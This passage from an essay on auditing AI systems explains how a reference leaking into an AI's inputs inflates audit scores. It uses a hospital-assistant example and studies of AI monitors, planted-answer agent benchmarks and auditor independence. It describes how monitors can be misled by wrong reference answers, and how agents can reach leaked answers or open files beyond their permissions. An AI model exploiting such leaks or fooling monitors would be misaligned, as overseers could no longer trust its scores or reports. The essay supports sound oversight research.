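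The second term is the assistant's own influence, which becomes part of the reference. If the reports have no effect, b is 0 and the measured validity is 0.50. If being told they are distressed makes patients more distressed, with b = 0.5, the measured validity rises to 0.76. If the nurses comfort patients with high reports, with b = −0.5, it falls to zero. The assistant's true validity for the patients' distress at the time of the report is 0.71 in all three cases.

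Unlike the wristband in the earlier examples, the nurse's record here may accurately measure how the patient feels when the nurse makes it. A better instrument would not solve the problem, because the patient's state has changed since the assistant made its report.

The essay recommends separating three situations: nobody sees the system's prediction, someone sees it but takes no action, or someone acts on it. Comparing them would show how much of the later agreement came from the prediction's effects. Dutta and colleagues created the first situation when they evaluated a sepsis model without showing its predictions to hospital staff. The essay also warns that a new questionnaire is little help if the person has spent weeks discussing their feelings with the AI.

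The essay presents an argument but no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often or how much AI systems change people in this way. According to the essay, people may also come to agree with an AI because it was right. Someone may have been anxious all along and recognised it only because the AI put it into words. Their later answer would then be more accurate than their first, but an auditor with only the two answers could not distinguish this from persuasion.

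### When both sides adjust

The two directions of influence can also combine. Suppose the nurse on the ward averages her own judgement with the assistant's reports, as the annotator did in the earlier model. The developer then adjusts the assistant until it reproduces her new ratings exactly.

The audit score has now risen from 0.50 to 1.00, but the assistant's true validity has risen only from 0.71 to 0.82. Further rounds will change nothing, because the nurse and the assistant no longer disagree about any patient. The assistant's score would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.58 if it had been measured against the ratings of an equally accurate nurse who had seen neither the reports nor the first nurse's ratings.

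## How can an auditor test for contamination and correct for it?

To find out why an assistant agrees with its reference, an auditor has to change either what the assistant reads or what she compares its reports with. The table shows four ways to do this, with results for the assistant that averages the wristband score with the conversation. That assistant's measured validity is 0.87 and its true validity is 0.82.

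| Test | What the auditor does | Result | What the result identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes the wristband score out of the assistant's input and scores the new reports against the wristband | The score falls to 0.50 | How much the audit score depends on the signal |
| Wrong value | Changes the wristband score that the assistant reads by a known amount | The report moves by half that amount | How far the assistant follows the signal when it is wrong |
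| Placebo | Shuffles the wristband scores among the patients before the assistant reads them, and scores the new reports against the correct ones | The score falls to 0.35 | Whether the signal's content matters or only its presence |
| Second reference | Compares the original reports with the ratings of an independent nurse | The score falls to 0.58 | How well the reports agree with a reference whose errors the assistant does not share |

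### Removing the signal

The simplest test is to remove the reference signal from the AI's inputs, but the result is easy to misread. Without the wristband score, the averaging assistant has only the conversation, and its score falls by 0.37 against the wristband but by only 0.08 against the nurse's ratings. The larger drop combines the inflation with the real help the wristband gave the assistant, and removal alone cannot separate them. Hu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they hid an evaluator's output from code-repair agents.

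An auditor can learn more by separating cases where the signal gives away the label from cases where it does not. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) with AI monitors, which are models that check another model's reasoning for mistakes. Eight monitors checked 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions, both with and without being given the correct final answer. According to the reference labels, 107 solutions contained an error, and 83 of those ended in a wrong answer. A monitor that knew the correct answer could identify those 83 without reading the reasoning.

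When the monitors had the answer, their average *balanced accuracy* rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The share flagged rose by 30 percentage points among solutions with a wrong answer. Among the 24 flawed solutions that still reached the right answer, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to 3). The monitors got better at checking answers but showed no sign of getting better at checking arguments. A program that compared only the final answers would have scored 0.888.

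The group of 24 is small, and only two of its errors undermined the argument for the answer. The auditor would need more such cases to know how well a monitor catches a serious flaw in the argument for a correct answer.

### Supplying a wrong value

Changing Anna's wristband score to check the assistant's explanation was a wrong-value test. The same test can show how much an audit score depends on a signal, because the AI still receives the same amount of information, but some of it is false.

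Yeadon and colleagues ran this test too, with seven of the monitors. They left each flawed solution unchanged but told the monitors that its wrong answer was correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found without help the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong. In 98 of those cases, it passed the solution once told that the wrong answer was correct.

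When the monitors received a wrong answer labelled as correct, they also flagged 58 percentage points more of the sound solutions. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, so their explanations could easily pass for real checking. Even Fable 5, the most accurate monitor without the answer, went from flagging 83% of flawed solutions to only 19% when told that their wrong answers were correct. Monitors can make such mistakes even when nobody plants a wrong answer, because 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer.

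### AcquaBench

AcquaBench applies the wrong-value test to agents that look up information. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, published it in July 2026. It uses questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each agent answers the same question under three conditions:

- **CLEAN:** the agent can search the passages that the benchmark supplies.
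- **GOLD:** one passage also contains a sentence that states the correct answer.
- **SHAM:** the passage contains the same sentence with a wrong answer, taken from another question and matched for type and approximate length.

The main experiment used 135 questions and three open models. The agents reached the passages through a search command, a lookup tool, a memory store or messages from another agent. Across these four routes, each model made 540 attempts in each condition. All four led to the same passages, so Luo and Peng do not treat them as independent replications.

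| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

GOLD scored 19 to 26 points higher than SHAM, which shows that success depended on whether the supplied value was correct. If the extra sentence had helped only by drawing attention to the right passage, GOLD and SHAM scores would have been similar. The gap combines a gain of 11 to 18 points over CLEAN from the correct sentence with a loss of 7 or 8 points from the wrong one.

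The planted answers also masked a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one under CLEAN but 0.6 points lower under GOLD. The interval for the GOLD difference ran from −5.2 to 4.1, so an auditor using those scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

In one variation, Luo and Peng split the answer between two passages. One said that a film was dedicated to a coded name, and the other said whose name the code stood for. The gap between GOLD and SHAM was still 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. But a detector that looked for a single passage matching both the question and the agent's answer could no longer tell leaked successes from honest ones. Its AUC had been at least 0.92 in the main experiment, and it fell to 0.38 and 0.14. An auditor who searches the logs for one page that links the question to the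 answer would miss this kind of leak, although the wrong-value test still detects it.

In the other variation, the planted sentence worded the answer differently from the answer key, for example "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street". The larger Qwen model then scored 10.5 points lower under GOLD than under CLEAN, and the gap between GOLD and SHAM disappeared. The scoring program may have marked copied answers wrong because of their wording. An auditor should therefore check not only whether the score changed but also whether the output moved towards the planted value.

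AcquaBench measures what happens when Luo and Peng plant an answer, but not how often agents find one on their own. It is also weighted toward questions with short answers, and all three models are small by current standards.

An auditor who plants absurd wrong values may underestimate how far an AI follows ordinary errors. In one SHAM case, the planted sentence named Oldham County as the author of a French screenplay, and Llama gave "Oldham County" as its answer, but other models are harder to fool with absurd values. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and asked AI judges to mark strictly against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the wrong reference 77% of the time when it was plausible and 50% when it was a random answer of the same general type.

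### Scrambling the signal

An AI may behave differently just because it receives a number, whatever the number is. In October 2026, Zhao, Pandey and Misra tested for this in *Proxy Confidence*. Their agent completed computer tasks one action at a time, while a smaller model estimated how likely each action was to be correct. Next to the result of each action, the agent saw this confidence score in the main condition and a random number between 0 and 1 in the placebo condition.

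| What the agent saw with each result | Success on shell-command tasks | Success on simulated app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| A notice that its actions were being audited, but no score | 38.9% | Not tested |
| A random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| The real confidence score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On the 193 shell-command tasks, results were 7.8 points better with the real score than with the random number, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). On the 417 app tasks, the two produced practically equal results (p = 0.92). If Zhao and colleagues had compared the real score only with no score, they would have credited its content with a gain of almost 14 points on the app tasks, even though a meaningless number produced nearly all of that gain.

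They suggest that the difference comes from how the tasks fail. Failures in the app tasks usually produce an error message, so the agent already has evidence that something is wrong. In a set of published attempts at the shell-command tasks, half of the wrong steps gave normal-looking output. The real score also predicted success poorly on the app tasks, with an AUC below 0.5, compared with 0.64 on the shell tasks.

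A random number is an imperfect placebo because it can differ from the real signal in other ways. Here the random numbers varied about twice as much as the real scores and were sometimes alarmingly low. Shuffling the real scores avoids this. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues had two agents review their finished actions with confidence scores attached either to the actions they belonged to or to different ones. On one set of tasks, both agents corrected more mistakes when the scores were correctly matched. On two other sets, where the agents could check their work directly, correctly matched scores gave no advantage.

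On the ward, shuffling the wristband scores among patients lowers the averaging assistant's score to 0.35, below the 0.50 it gets with no wristband data, because the assistant still uses the numbers but they now belong to other patients. If the wristband data had only made the assistant pay more attention to the conversation, shuffling would not have lowered its score.

### Scoring against a second reference

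With a second reference, the auditor can keep the reports that the assistant has already written. Li and colleagues used a depression questionnaire as the second reference, and on the ward the auditor uses the independent nurse's ratings.

The fall from 0.87 to 0.58 exaggerates the inflation, because the nurse's errors weaken the correlation. Comparing covariances avoids this problem, since unrelated errors do not change them. The reports have a covariance of 1.5 with the wristband scores and 1 with the nurse's ratings. The difference of 0.5 comes from the wristband's errors.

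The auditor can also calculate the true validity. The wristband scores and the nurse's ratings share only the patients' distress, so the covariance between them, which is 1, equals the variance of distress. The reports have a variance of 1.5, so their true validity is 1 / √(1.5 × 1) = 0.82. The auditor doesn't need to know how accurate the wristband or the nurse is, but she must assume that the nurse's errors are unrelated to those of the wristband and the assistant, and that the nurse and the wristband use the same units.

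For detectors scored by AUC, Xiao defines a normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − (AUC against the target ÷ AUC against the reference)

For the first four patients on the ward, the AUC was 1 against the wristband and 0.75 against actual distress, a gap of 0.25. The auditor needs both labels for the same cases. If one AUC comes from Monday's patients and the other from Tuesday's, the gap will also reflect how hard the patients in each group were to tell apart. For this reason, Xiao does not report a gap for the email guardrail.

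Even with both labels, the gap does not measure how much contamination contributed. If the reference's errors are unrelated to the detector's, the gap is usually negative. For example, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 against the target and 0.74 against the reference has a gap of −0.22. A gap of zero can mean that inflation and attenuation have cancelled out. The gap is also undefined when the AUC against the reference is zero and unstable when it is close to zero. A detector that is perfect against the reference but no better than guessing against the target has a gap of 0.5, not 1, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

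### Correcting the wristband audit

Without a nurse, the auditor can still correct the score if she knows how accurate the wristband is. Suppose an earlier study found that the wristband's errors have a variance of 1.

1. She adds a small random amount to each wristband score before the assistant reads it, records the amount, and leaves the conversation unchanged. When she raises a score by 0.2, the report rises by 0.1 on average. The assistant's *reliance* on the wristband is therefore 0.5.
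2. The wristband's own errors should affect the reports in the same proportion. They contribute 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the covariance between the original reports and the original wristband scores.
3. That covariance is 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 1, which is the covariance between the reports and the patients' distress.
4. The wristband scores have a variance of 2, of which 1 is error, so distress has a variance of 1. The reports have a variance of 1.5. The true validity is 1 / √(1.5 × 1) = 0.82.

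In the notation of the model, with β for reliance,

true validity = (Cov(A, R) − β × Var(E)) / √(Var(A) × (Var(R) − Var(E)))

The same formula gives 0.71 both for the assistant that copies the wristband (reliance 1) and for the one that uses only its own evidence (reliance 0).

### Where the correction can fail

The correction assumes that the assistant follows large errors in the same proportion as small ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that language models often do not. When given documents containing altered facts, the models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth. In one example, the correct maximum dose of a drug was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, 45 mg when a document gave that dose, and 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg.

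How far a model follows an altered input also depends on what it already knows. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered dates by up to 200 years. When models knew the correct date, they quickly stopped following the document as the error grew, but when they didn't, they still followed it more than 70% of the time. The averaging assistant might similarly discount a high wristband score when Ben mentions the stairs, but not when a patient says nothing. The auditor should therefore test several noise levels and compare patients who talk a lot with those who say little.

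Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured reliance on an input that is noisy in real life. They asked seven language models what share of savings each of 800 real US households should hold in stocks. Each household had answered a question about its willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009. Changing only that answer by one step on its four-step scale moved the recommended share by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points, depending on the model. In a further test with a scale from 0 to 10, the response was almost a straight line through the middle and flattened at the top, so a single figure for reliance would describe most of those clients well, but not those most willing to take risks.

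The correction also requires the variance of the wristband's errors, which is easy to overestimate or underestimate. The two answers in the household survey correlate at 0.47, but some people's attitudes may have changed during the 2008 financial crisis, in which case the answers are more reliable than that correlation implies. On the ward, if the auditor put two wristbands on each patient, both would react to the stairs. Their agreement would lead her to underestimate the error variance and subtract too little.

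The noise also must not change how the assistant behaves. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that the risk answer was unreliable, some gave steadier advice but relied more on the client's age. The recommended stock share for clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. An auditor who tells the assistant about the noise would therefore change the behavior she is trying to measure. She also needs to repeat some requests unchanged, because the models' advice varied by 0.6 to 4.2 points even when the prompt was identical.

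The wristband's errors may also reach the assistant through the patient, who may see a high score and then tell the assistant that they feel stressed. Adding noise to the assistant's copy of the score would not reveal this influence, so the correction would leave some of the inflation.

### Why reliance is not contamination

Equal weights gave the most accurate reports, so a reliance of 0.5 is not a fault in the assistant. The inflation in the covariance equals the reliance times the variance of the wristband's errors, and it disappears when the auditor uses the independent nurse's ratings as the reference.

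Similarly, Luo and Peng say that an agent is not contaminated merely because it retrieves a passage that the benchmark allows. Yeadon and colleagues accept that a monitor may reasonably trust an answer that it has been told is correct, but they object to presenting the resulting score as a measure of how well the monitor checks reasoning.

An AI can still rely on a signal too much. Bakshi and colleagues calculate how far an adviser should trust the risk answer, given its reliability ρ and the share R² of its variation that the client's other details already predict:

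justified weight = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

When a client's answer moves by one step, the adviser should change its estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a step. Most of the models responded to the answer as strongly as they did when told it was very reliable. If that response reflects each model's standard for how attitude should affect advice, proper discounting would shrink the swings in its advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. This is a criticism of the advice but isn't evidence of contamination, because nobody scored the advice against the risk answers.

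### What to report without a second reference

An auditor who has no second reference and does not know the wristband's accuracy cannot give a single figure for true validity, but she can calculate it under a range of assumptions. The table shows the corrected figures for the three assistants, assuming different shares of the variance in wristband scores come from distress.

| Assumed share due to distress | Uses only its own evidence | Copies the wristband | Averages the two |
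|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The averaging assistant's validity hardly changes with the wristband's accuracy, so the auditor could report it with some confidence, as long as the correction's other assumptions hold. The other two assistants swap ranks, because copying the wristband works well if it is good, but an assistant that disagrees with it may be right if it is poor. The auditor should not rank these two until somebody has tested the wristband.

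Her report should include:

- the original score, described as agreement with the wristband
- the score after she removed the wristband data from the assistant's input
- the assistant's reliance on the wristband, with the sizes of noise she tried
- the corrected validity under each assumption about the wristband's accuracy

Yeadon and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the shared signal reveals the label and cases in which it does not. On the ward, she could list the patients whose conversation and wristband score conflict, such as Carla, who says she is grieving but has a score of 33. If the hospital can conduct only a few careful interviews, interviewing these patients would reveal the most about which source to believe. But she should not estimate overall validity from them, because she chose them for being unusual.

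## What must be kept apart in an oversight design?

The auditor on the ward could correct her score only by assuming she knew the size of the wristband's errors. She would need fewer assumptions if the AI's errors could not become correlated with the reference's errors. This can happen in at least five ways, and an auditor who prevents four of them can still get an inflated score from the fifth.

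### Five separations

| Separation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Value | The AI cannot read the reference or a copy of it |
| Source | The reference comes from an instrument that uses neither the AI's inputs nor its outputs |
| Time | The AI's outputs are final before anyone reveals the reference or acts on it |
| Feedback | Verdicts do not return to the AI or its developer, or return only in small amounts |
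| Maker | No closely related model produces the reference |

Each of the failures below can happen even if the other four rules hold. The auditor now uses a nurse's ratings as the reference instead of the wristband, and the errors in those ratings have a variance of 1, as in the earlier model.

If the assistant can open the nurse's spreadsheet, as in the earlier example, the audit fails on value, even if the nurse never looked at the wristbands and the auditor reads the ratings only after the reports are in.

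Suppose the spreadsheet is locked, but the nurse checks each wristband and records the average of its score and her own judgement. Although the two assistants are equally accurate, the one that copies the wristband then scores 0.87 and the one that uses only its own evidence scores 0.58. This is a failure of source, because the nurse's record depends partly on the wristband that one assistant copies. Under the same rule, the nurse can't read the assistant's reports, just as psychologists keep test scores from supervisors.

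The assistant's outputs need to be fixed before the reference ratings are made, because people act on what they know. Suppose a nurse who never looks at the wristband rates Carla's distress at 7 and asks the chaplain to visit her. The rating is kept from the assistant, but the visit appears in the patient record, and an assistant that writes its report an hour later can infer that Carla was distressed. Fixing the outputs first also stops people from choosing among them. If the assistant updates its reports every hour, an auditor who already has the ratings could pick the report that agrees best with them.

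Feedback can inflate the score even if nobody outside the audit sees any individual rating. Suppose half of the nurse's error variance comes from rating talkative patients too high, and talkativeness is unrelated to distress. The assistant can measure how much each patient talks. A version that adds the nurse's bias to its own evidence scores 0.67 instead of 0.50, but its true validity falls from 0.71 to 0.63. A developer who sees only the overall scores and keeps the highest-scoring version will choose the biased one.

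The maker rule would matter if a second language model replaced the nurse and rated the patients from the night staff's notes, which the assistant never receives. If both models belonged to the same family and both mistook gallows humour for cheerfulness, they would underrate the same patients. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the assistant that uses only its own evidence would score 0.75 instead of 0.50.

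### Keeping the answer out of reach

Locking the file that holds the reference value doesn't guarantee that the agent can't reach it, because there may be another route to the answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for people who design tests for AI agents, which includes isolating the agent fully from the correct answers and clearing all leftover data before each task. Its example of leftover data comes from KernelBench, which tests whether an AI can write programs for graphics processors. The test software left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a program could find them by reading past the end of its own data.

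The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns of success. An agent that succeeds only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. On the ward, the auditor might be suspicious of an assistant that is right about Carla, whose distress is hard to detect, but wrong about several patients who openly say they are frightened.

HarnessAudit, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) published in May 2026, builds the value and time separations into each run. It tests a *harness*, the software that gives AI agents their tools and passes messages between them, on 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. An audit has three phases:

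1. **Setup.** The framework creates a simulated workplace, along with the checkpoints and rules it will use for scoring. No agent can see these.
2. **Execution.** The agents work until they finish, and nothing scores them along the way. The framework records every tool call, every file or record they open and every message between them, and saves the state of the workplace before and after.
3. **Judging.** Only now does the framework load the hidden rules and apply them to the records.

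The evidence comes from these records instead of the agents' own accounts of what they did. This lets the audit detect an agent that gives a correct, harmless answer after opening files it had no permission to read.

Hiding the rules during a run does not provide the feedback separation, because a developer can still see the scores afterwards and revise the harness to raise them. The maker separation is also uncertain. An automatic process drafts each task, and then two or three people review it, including its permissions and scoring rules. If a language model did the drafting, an agent built on a related model might treat the same files as necessary for a task, and the reviewers might not notice.

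An auditor can test isolation by inspecting everything that reaches the agent. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, did this for SolveBind, a system for agents that operate apps and websites. They checked what the model could see on screen, in tool results and in the feedback after each action, and found no answers or other information reserved for the evaluator. They state that the check covers only the connections and fields they inspected and is "not a formal information-flow proof".

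The agent's logs provide a second check, and Mohl and colleagues calculated how many an auditor needs to read. Suppose 5% of runs contain a breach and a human reviewer recognises 80% of the breaches in the logs she reads. Each log then has a 4% chance of revealing a breach, and the chance of finding none in 75 randomly chosen logs is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain a breach. An AI scanner that catches only half of the breaches would need about 120 logs. Neither sample would reveal a breach that leaves no trace in the logs.

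### What medical checklists ask

Medical researchers have turned several of these separations into standard questions. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies of models that predict health outcomes, with 18 questions about how the researchers evaluated a model. Its term "predictor" means an input to the model, and its "outcome" corresponds to the reference.

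One question reads: "Were outcome assessments made without use or knowledge of predictor data?" "Use" covers incorporation bias, and "knowledge" covers the doctor who has seen the test result. The original wristband audit fails on this question because its outcome is one of the predictors.

Another question is whether researchers assessed the predictors without knowing the outcome. A study would fail this test if a nurse wrote notes for the assistant after rating the patient. A third question is whether the model's inputs would be available when the model is meant to be used, which excludes anything that staff record later, such as the chaplain's visit.

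Assessors weigh the answers to these questions and then judge the risk of bias as low, high or unclear, so one "no" does not necessarily make the risk high. None of the questions covers whether a related model produced the outcome. A question about data leakage might catch some cases of repeated feedback, but none directly covers whether the developer has received earlier verdicts based on the same reference.

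The QUADAS tools serve the same purpose for studies of diagnostic tests. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* reproduces the questions of the second version. They require that whoever reads the test doesn't know the reference diagnosis, and that whoever makes the reference diagnosis doesn't know the test result. Another question is whether the researchers chose the threshold for a positive result in advance, which is part of the time separation.

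But these questions concern what people know. Suppose a computer calculates the reference diagnosis with a formula that includes the new blood test, and no doctor sees the blood result. Everyone is blinded, but the study still has incorporation bias. QUADAS-2 has no separate question about this bias.

The current version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now define the ideal trial for their question before judging any real study against it. The "reference standard" part of QUADAS-2 is now called "target condition". The new name at least draws attention first to what the test should detect, and then to how the researchers recorded it.

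### Auditors that help with the work

Some systems deliberately give up the feedback and maker separations. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides long computer tasks among three AI roles. A manager sets the next piece of work, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. The auditor receives the executor's report but not its reasoning, and must base its verdict on what it finds in the files or on the screen. The manager then receives the verdict and decides what to do next.

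This arrangement raised the share of tasks completed on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, from 51.8% to 80.7% without changing the model. Withholding the auditor's feedback would defeat its purpose here. But the share of work the auditor marks "complete" would be a poor measure of success, because the system keeps revising until the auditor approves the work. By default, the same model also plays all three roles, so the auditor may overlook mistakes the executor tends to make. The 80.7% is informative because the benchmark scored the finished work separately.

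A hospital could use the same division. One nurse could correct the assistant's reports every day and send her corrections straight to the developer, as long as the auditor never uses her ratings to measure the assistant.

### Grading an auditor's independence

The maker separation is a matter of degree, since two models can share a developer, some training data or only a few tools. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales.

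| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team with the same managers | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays |
| What the auditor shares with the agent | The same model, tools and safeguards | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | At most a cloud provider | No trained component, and a separate route to the data |
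| Who could alter the evidence unnoticed | The agent itself | The operator or the model's provider | The provider, by inventing records before it commits them to the log | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three scales. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weak point. An auditor under the company's control can sign anything, a related model misses what the agent misses, and forged records can support any conclusion. A regulator's own auditor would therefore get a 0 if it used the agent's model and relied on the agent's account of events. If a company won't disclose which components the agent and auditor share, the grade on the second scale can't be higher than 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

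Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how such grades might affect fault detection. An internal team that uses a second agent from the same family and relies on the provider's logs finds and reports 5.9% of the missed faults in two of four categories and none in the other two. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family but has tamper-evident records finds at least 8.9% in every category. An internal team with an unrelated model and the best records finds at least 51.6%. These figures are based on assumed values, not observations of real audits, and the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other assumptions they consider.

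Using the lowest grade as the overall grade also has a weakness. The internal team with the unrelated model gets a 1 overall because its managers are not independent. An audit with a 2 on every scale gets a 2, but finds only 45.8% of faults in its worst categories. One step can matter more on some scales than on others. Averaging the scales would be worse, though. Ghanem and Al-Bander found that the average overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, while the lowest grade did so in 27%.

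None of the three scales measures whether the audited AI has read the reference. Suppose a health regulator appoints and pays the auditor on the ward. She calculates the correlation with a simple statistics program, gets the wristband scores directly from the manufacturer, and can prove that nobody has altered them. She could score 3 on every scale. But the assistant would still divide the same scores by ten, so the correlation of 0.997 would still be weak evidence about the patients.

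Of Ghanem and Al-Bander's requirements, the separate route to the data comes closest to addressing criterion contamination. They explain it as protection against a faulty connection, such as one that cuts off long files for both the agent and the auditor. It could also be read more broadly as forbidding any data that the AI also receives, in which case the wristband audit would fail. They come closer to the problem when they mention a shared component that no software inventory lists, which is a mistake made both by whoever configured the agent and by whoever wrote the check. Choosing the wristband as both input and reference is arguably a mistake of that kind.

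They also want every important record to state whether the measurement was completed, which population it came from, and what was left out. On the ward, this would reveal that agitated patients often take their wristbands off, but not that the assistant reads the scores.

### Why a hundred similar auditors count as two

Adding auditors can do little to reduce the risk that one auditor shares the AI's blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with a formula from survey research. Suppose *n* auditors look for the same fault, and each scores 1 if they miss it and 0 if they find it. Let *v* be the variance of each score, and ρ the correlation between any two scores.

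The variance of their average has *n* terms for the individual auditors and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the average = (nv + n(n − 1)ρv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the auditors were independent, *m* of them would have an average with a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent auditors that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this becomes 2n / (n + 1). Two auditors are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, nine to 1.8, and 99 to 1.98. The number never reaches 2, because *n* is always smaller than *n* + 1. For other positive correlations, the upper limit is 1/ρ.

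"Worth two" here means that the panel's average is about as steady as the average of two independent auditors. It doesn't measure the chance that all of the panel's auditors overlook the same fault. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, two independent auditors will both miss 1% of faults, but two whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 will both miss 5.5%.

How much additional auditors help depends on why the auditors agree. If every member of the family misses certain faults, adding auditors eventually stops helping. If faults only range from easy to hard to detect, a larger panel keeps finding more of them. For a correlation of 0.44, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that 4.6% of faults would get past all nine auditors on a panel in the first case, and 0.9% in the second. The correlation between pairs is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to test panels of at least three to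 distinguish them.

Adding similar auditors can make a contaminated audit worse. In the ward model, suppose that a related AI produces the reference and that half of each model's error variance is common to the whole family. The assistant that uses only its own evidence then has a measured validity of 0.75. Replacing the single AI with the average of a very large panel from the same family raises the measured validity to 0.87, while the true validity remains 0.71. Averaging removes the errors peculiar to each member but keeps the ones they have in common, which the assistant shares. An auditor with the budget for nine raters would do better to look for two with little in common.

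### What the separations cost

Keeping the wristband data from the assistant would make its reports less accurate than the ones the nurses use. Isolation can also make a test less realistic. HarnessAudit can control what its agents see because they work with simulated services and never use real users' data. Its results may therefore not fully apply in a working office.

Restricting feedback makes it harder for the developer to improve the assistant, because a developer who learns only that a version failed doesn't know what to fix. The auditor can give the developer a separate set of cases with full explanations, provided she never uses those cases for scoring. The automated research loop similarly kept its blind test separate from the scores that guided it.

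A second reference takes time to collect. If a nurse needs ten minutes for each patient, rating 100 patients takes about 17 hours. Under the model's assumptions, and with normally distributed values, the auditor could then estimate the averaging assistant's true validity as 0.82, give or take 0.14. Halving that margin to about 0.07 requires four times as many patients, which would take about 67 hours.

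The auditor can still test the assistant fairly if she leaves the wristband data in its input and uses a different reference for a random sample of patients. The ward keeps its better reports, and the wristband's errors no longer count in the assistant's favour. The sample has to be random for the result to apply to the whole ward. It should also be kept secret from the assistant, which might otherwise treat those patients differently.

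This works only as well as the second reference. A nurse who only watches Carla lying still may judge her to be calm, as the wristband does. If the nurse's errors correlate with the wristband's at 0.3, an auditor who assumes they are unrelated will estimate a validity of 0.81 for the assistant that copies the wristband and 0.62 for the one that uses only its own evidence. The true validity of both is 0.71. The estimates are still biased in favour of the copier, though less than in the original audit.

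Some targets have no usable second reference, and keeping more parts of the audit separate will not create one. If a patient cannot speak and has no visitors, the auditor may have only bodily signals, and it can take years to learn whether an AI's advice served someone's interests. In such cases, the auditor has to make a narrower claim or report a range of values, as described earlier.

### The wristband audit, redesigned

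The hospital still wants to know whether the assistant's reports are accurate. The auditor could proceed as follows.

1. **She writes down the claim.** On this ward, where patients wear wristbands, the assistant's reports follow the fear or sadness that patients have felt during the past hour.
2. **She chooses people to provide the reference.** A nurse from another ward asks each patient a few fixed questions, with the wristband's display covered. A patient who hides their fear from the assistant may also hide it from the nurse, so the auditor asks a visiting relative for a separate rating whenever possible. She compares the reports with each set of ratings separately. This provides the source and maker separations.
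3. **She draws 400 patients at random.** The list stays out of any system that the assistant can read.
4. **The assistant works as usual, with the wristband data.** The hospital's software locks each report before the nurse begins her questions, which provides the time separation. Ward staff receive the report when she has finished, so that they cannot comfort the patient in the meantime and change what she is about to rate. Urgent reports go to staff immediately. The auditor records how many there were, because dropping them would remove some of the most distressed patients from the sample.
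5. **The raters write on paper.** The auditor keeps the ratings outside the hospital's records until the last report is in, then reads 75 randomly chosen logs for signs that the assistant obtained them. This provides the value separation and a check on it.
6. **A second copy of the assistant reports on the same patients without wristband data.** It receives the same conversations, and nobody on the ward sees its reports.
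7. **The developer learns only whether the assistant met a standard that the auditor set in advance.** The next version faces new patients. If she instead reused the same 400 for ten pass-or-fail verdicts, the limit from learning theory would allow up to nine percentage points of inflation in a right-or-wrong score.

The auditor does not need every separation for every claim.

| Claim | What she compares | Separations needed |
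|---|---|---|
| The assistant relays the wristband score | Its reports and the wristband scores | None, because the claim is about the score itself |
| Its reports follow distress on this ward | Its reports and the raters' judgements | Value, source, time and maker; also feedback if the developer has had earlier verdicts from these raters |
| It would also work on a ward without wristbands | The second copy's reports and the raters' judgements | The same, with the wristband data removed from the input |
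| A version that the developer revised after the audit is better | Both versions' reports and ratings of new patients | All five |
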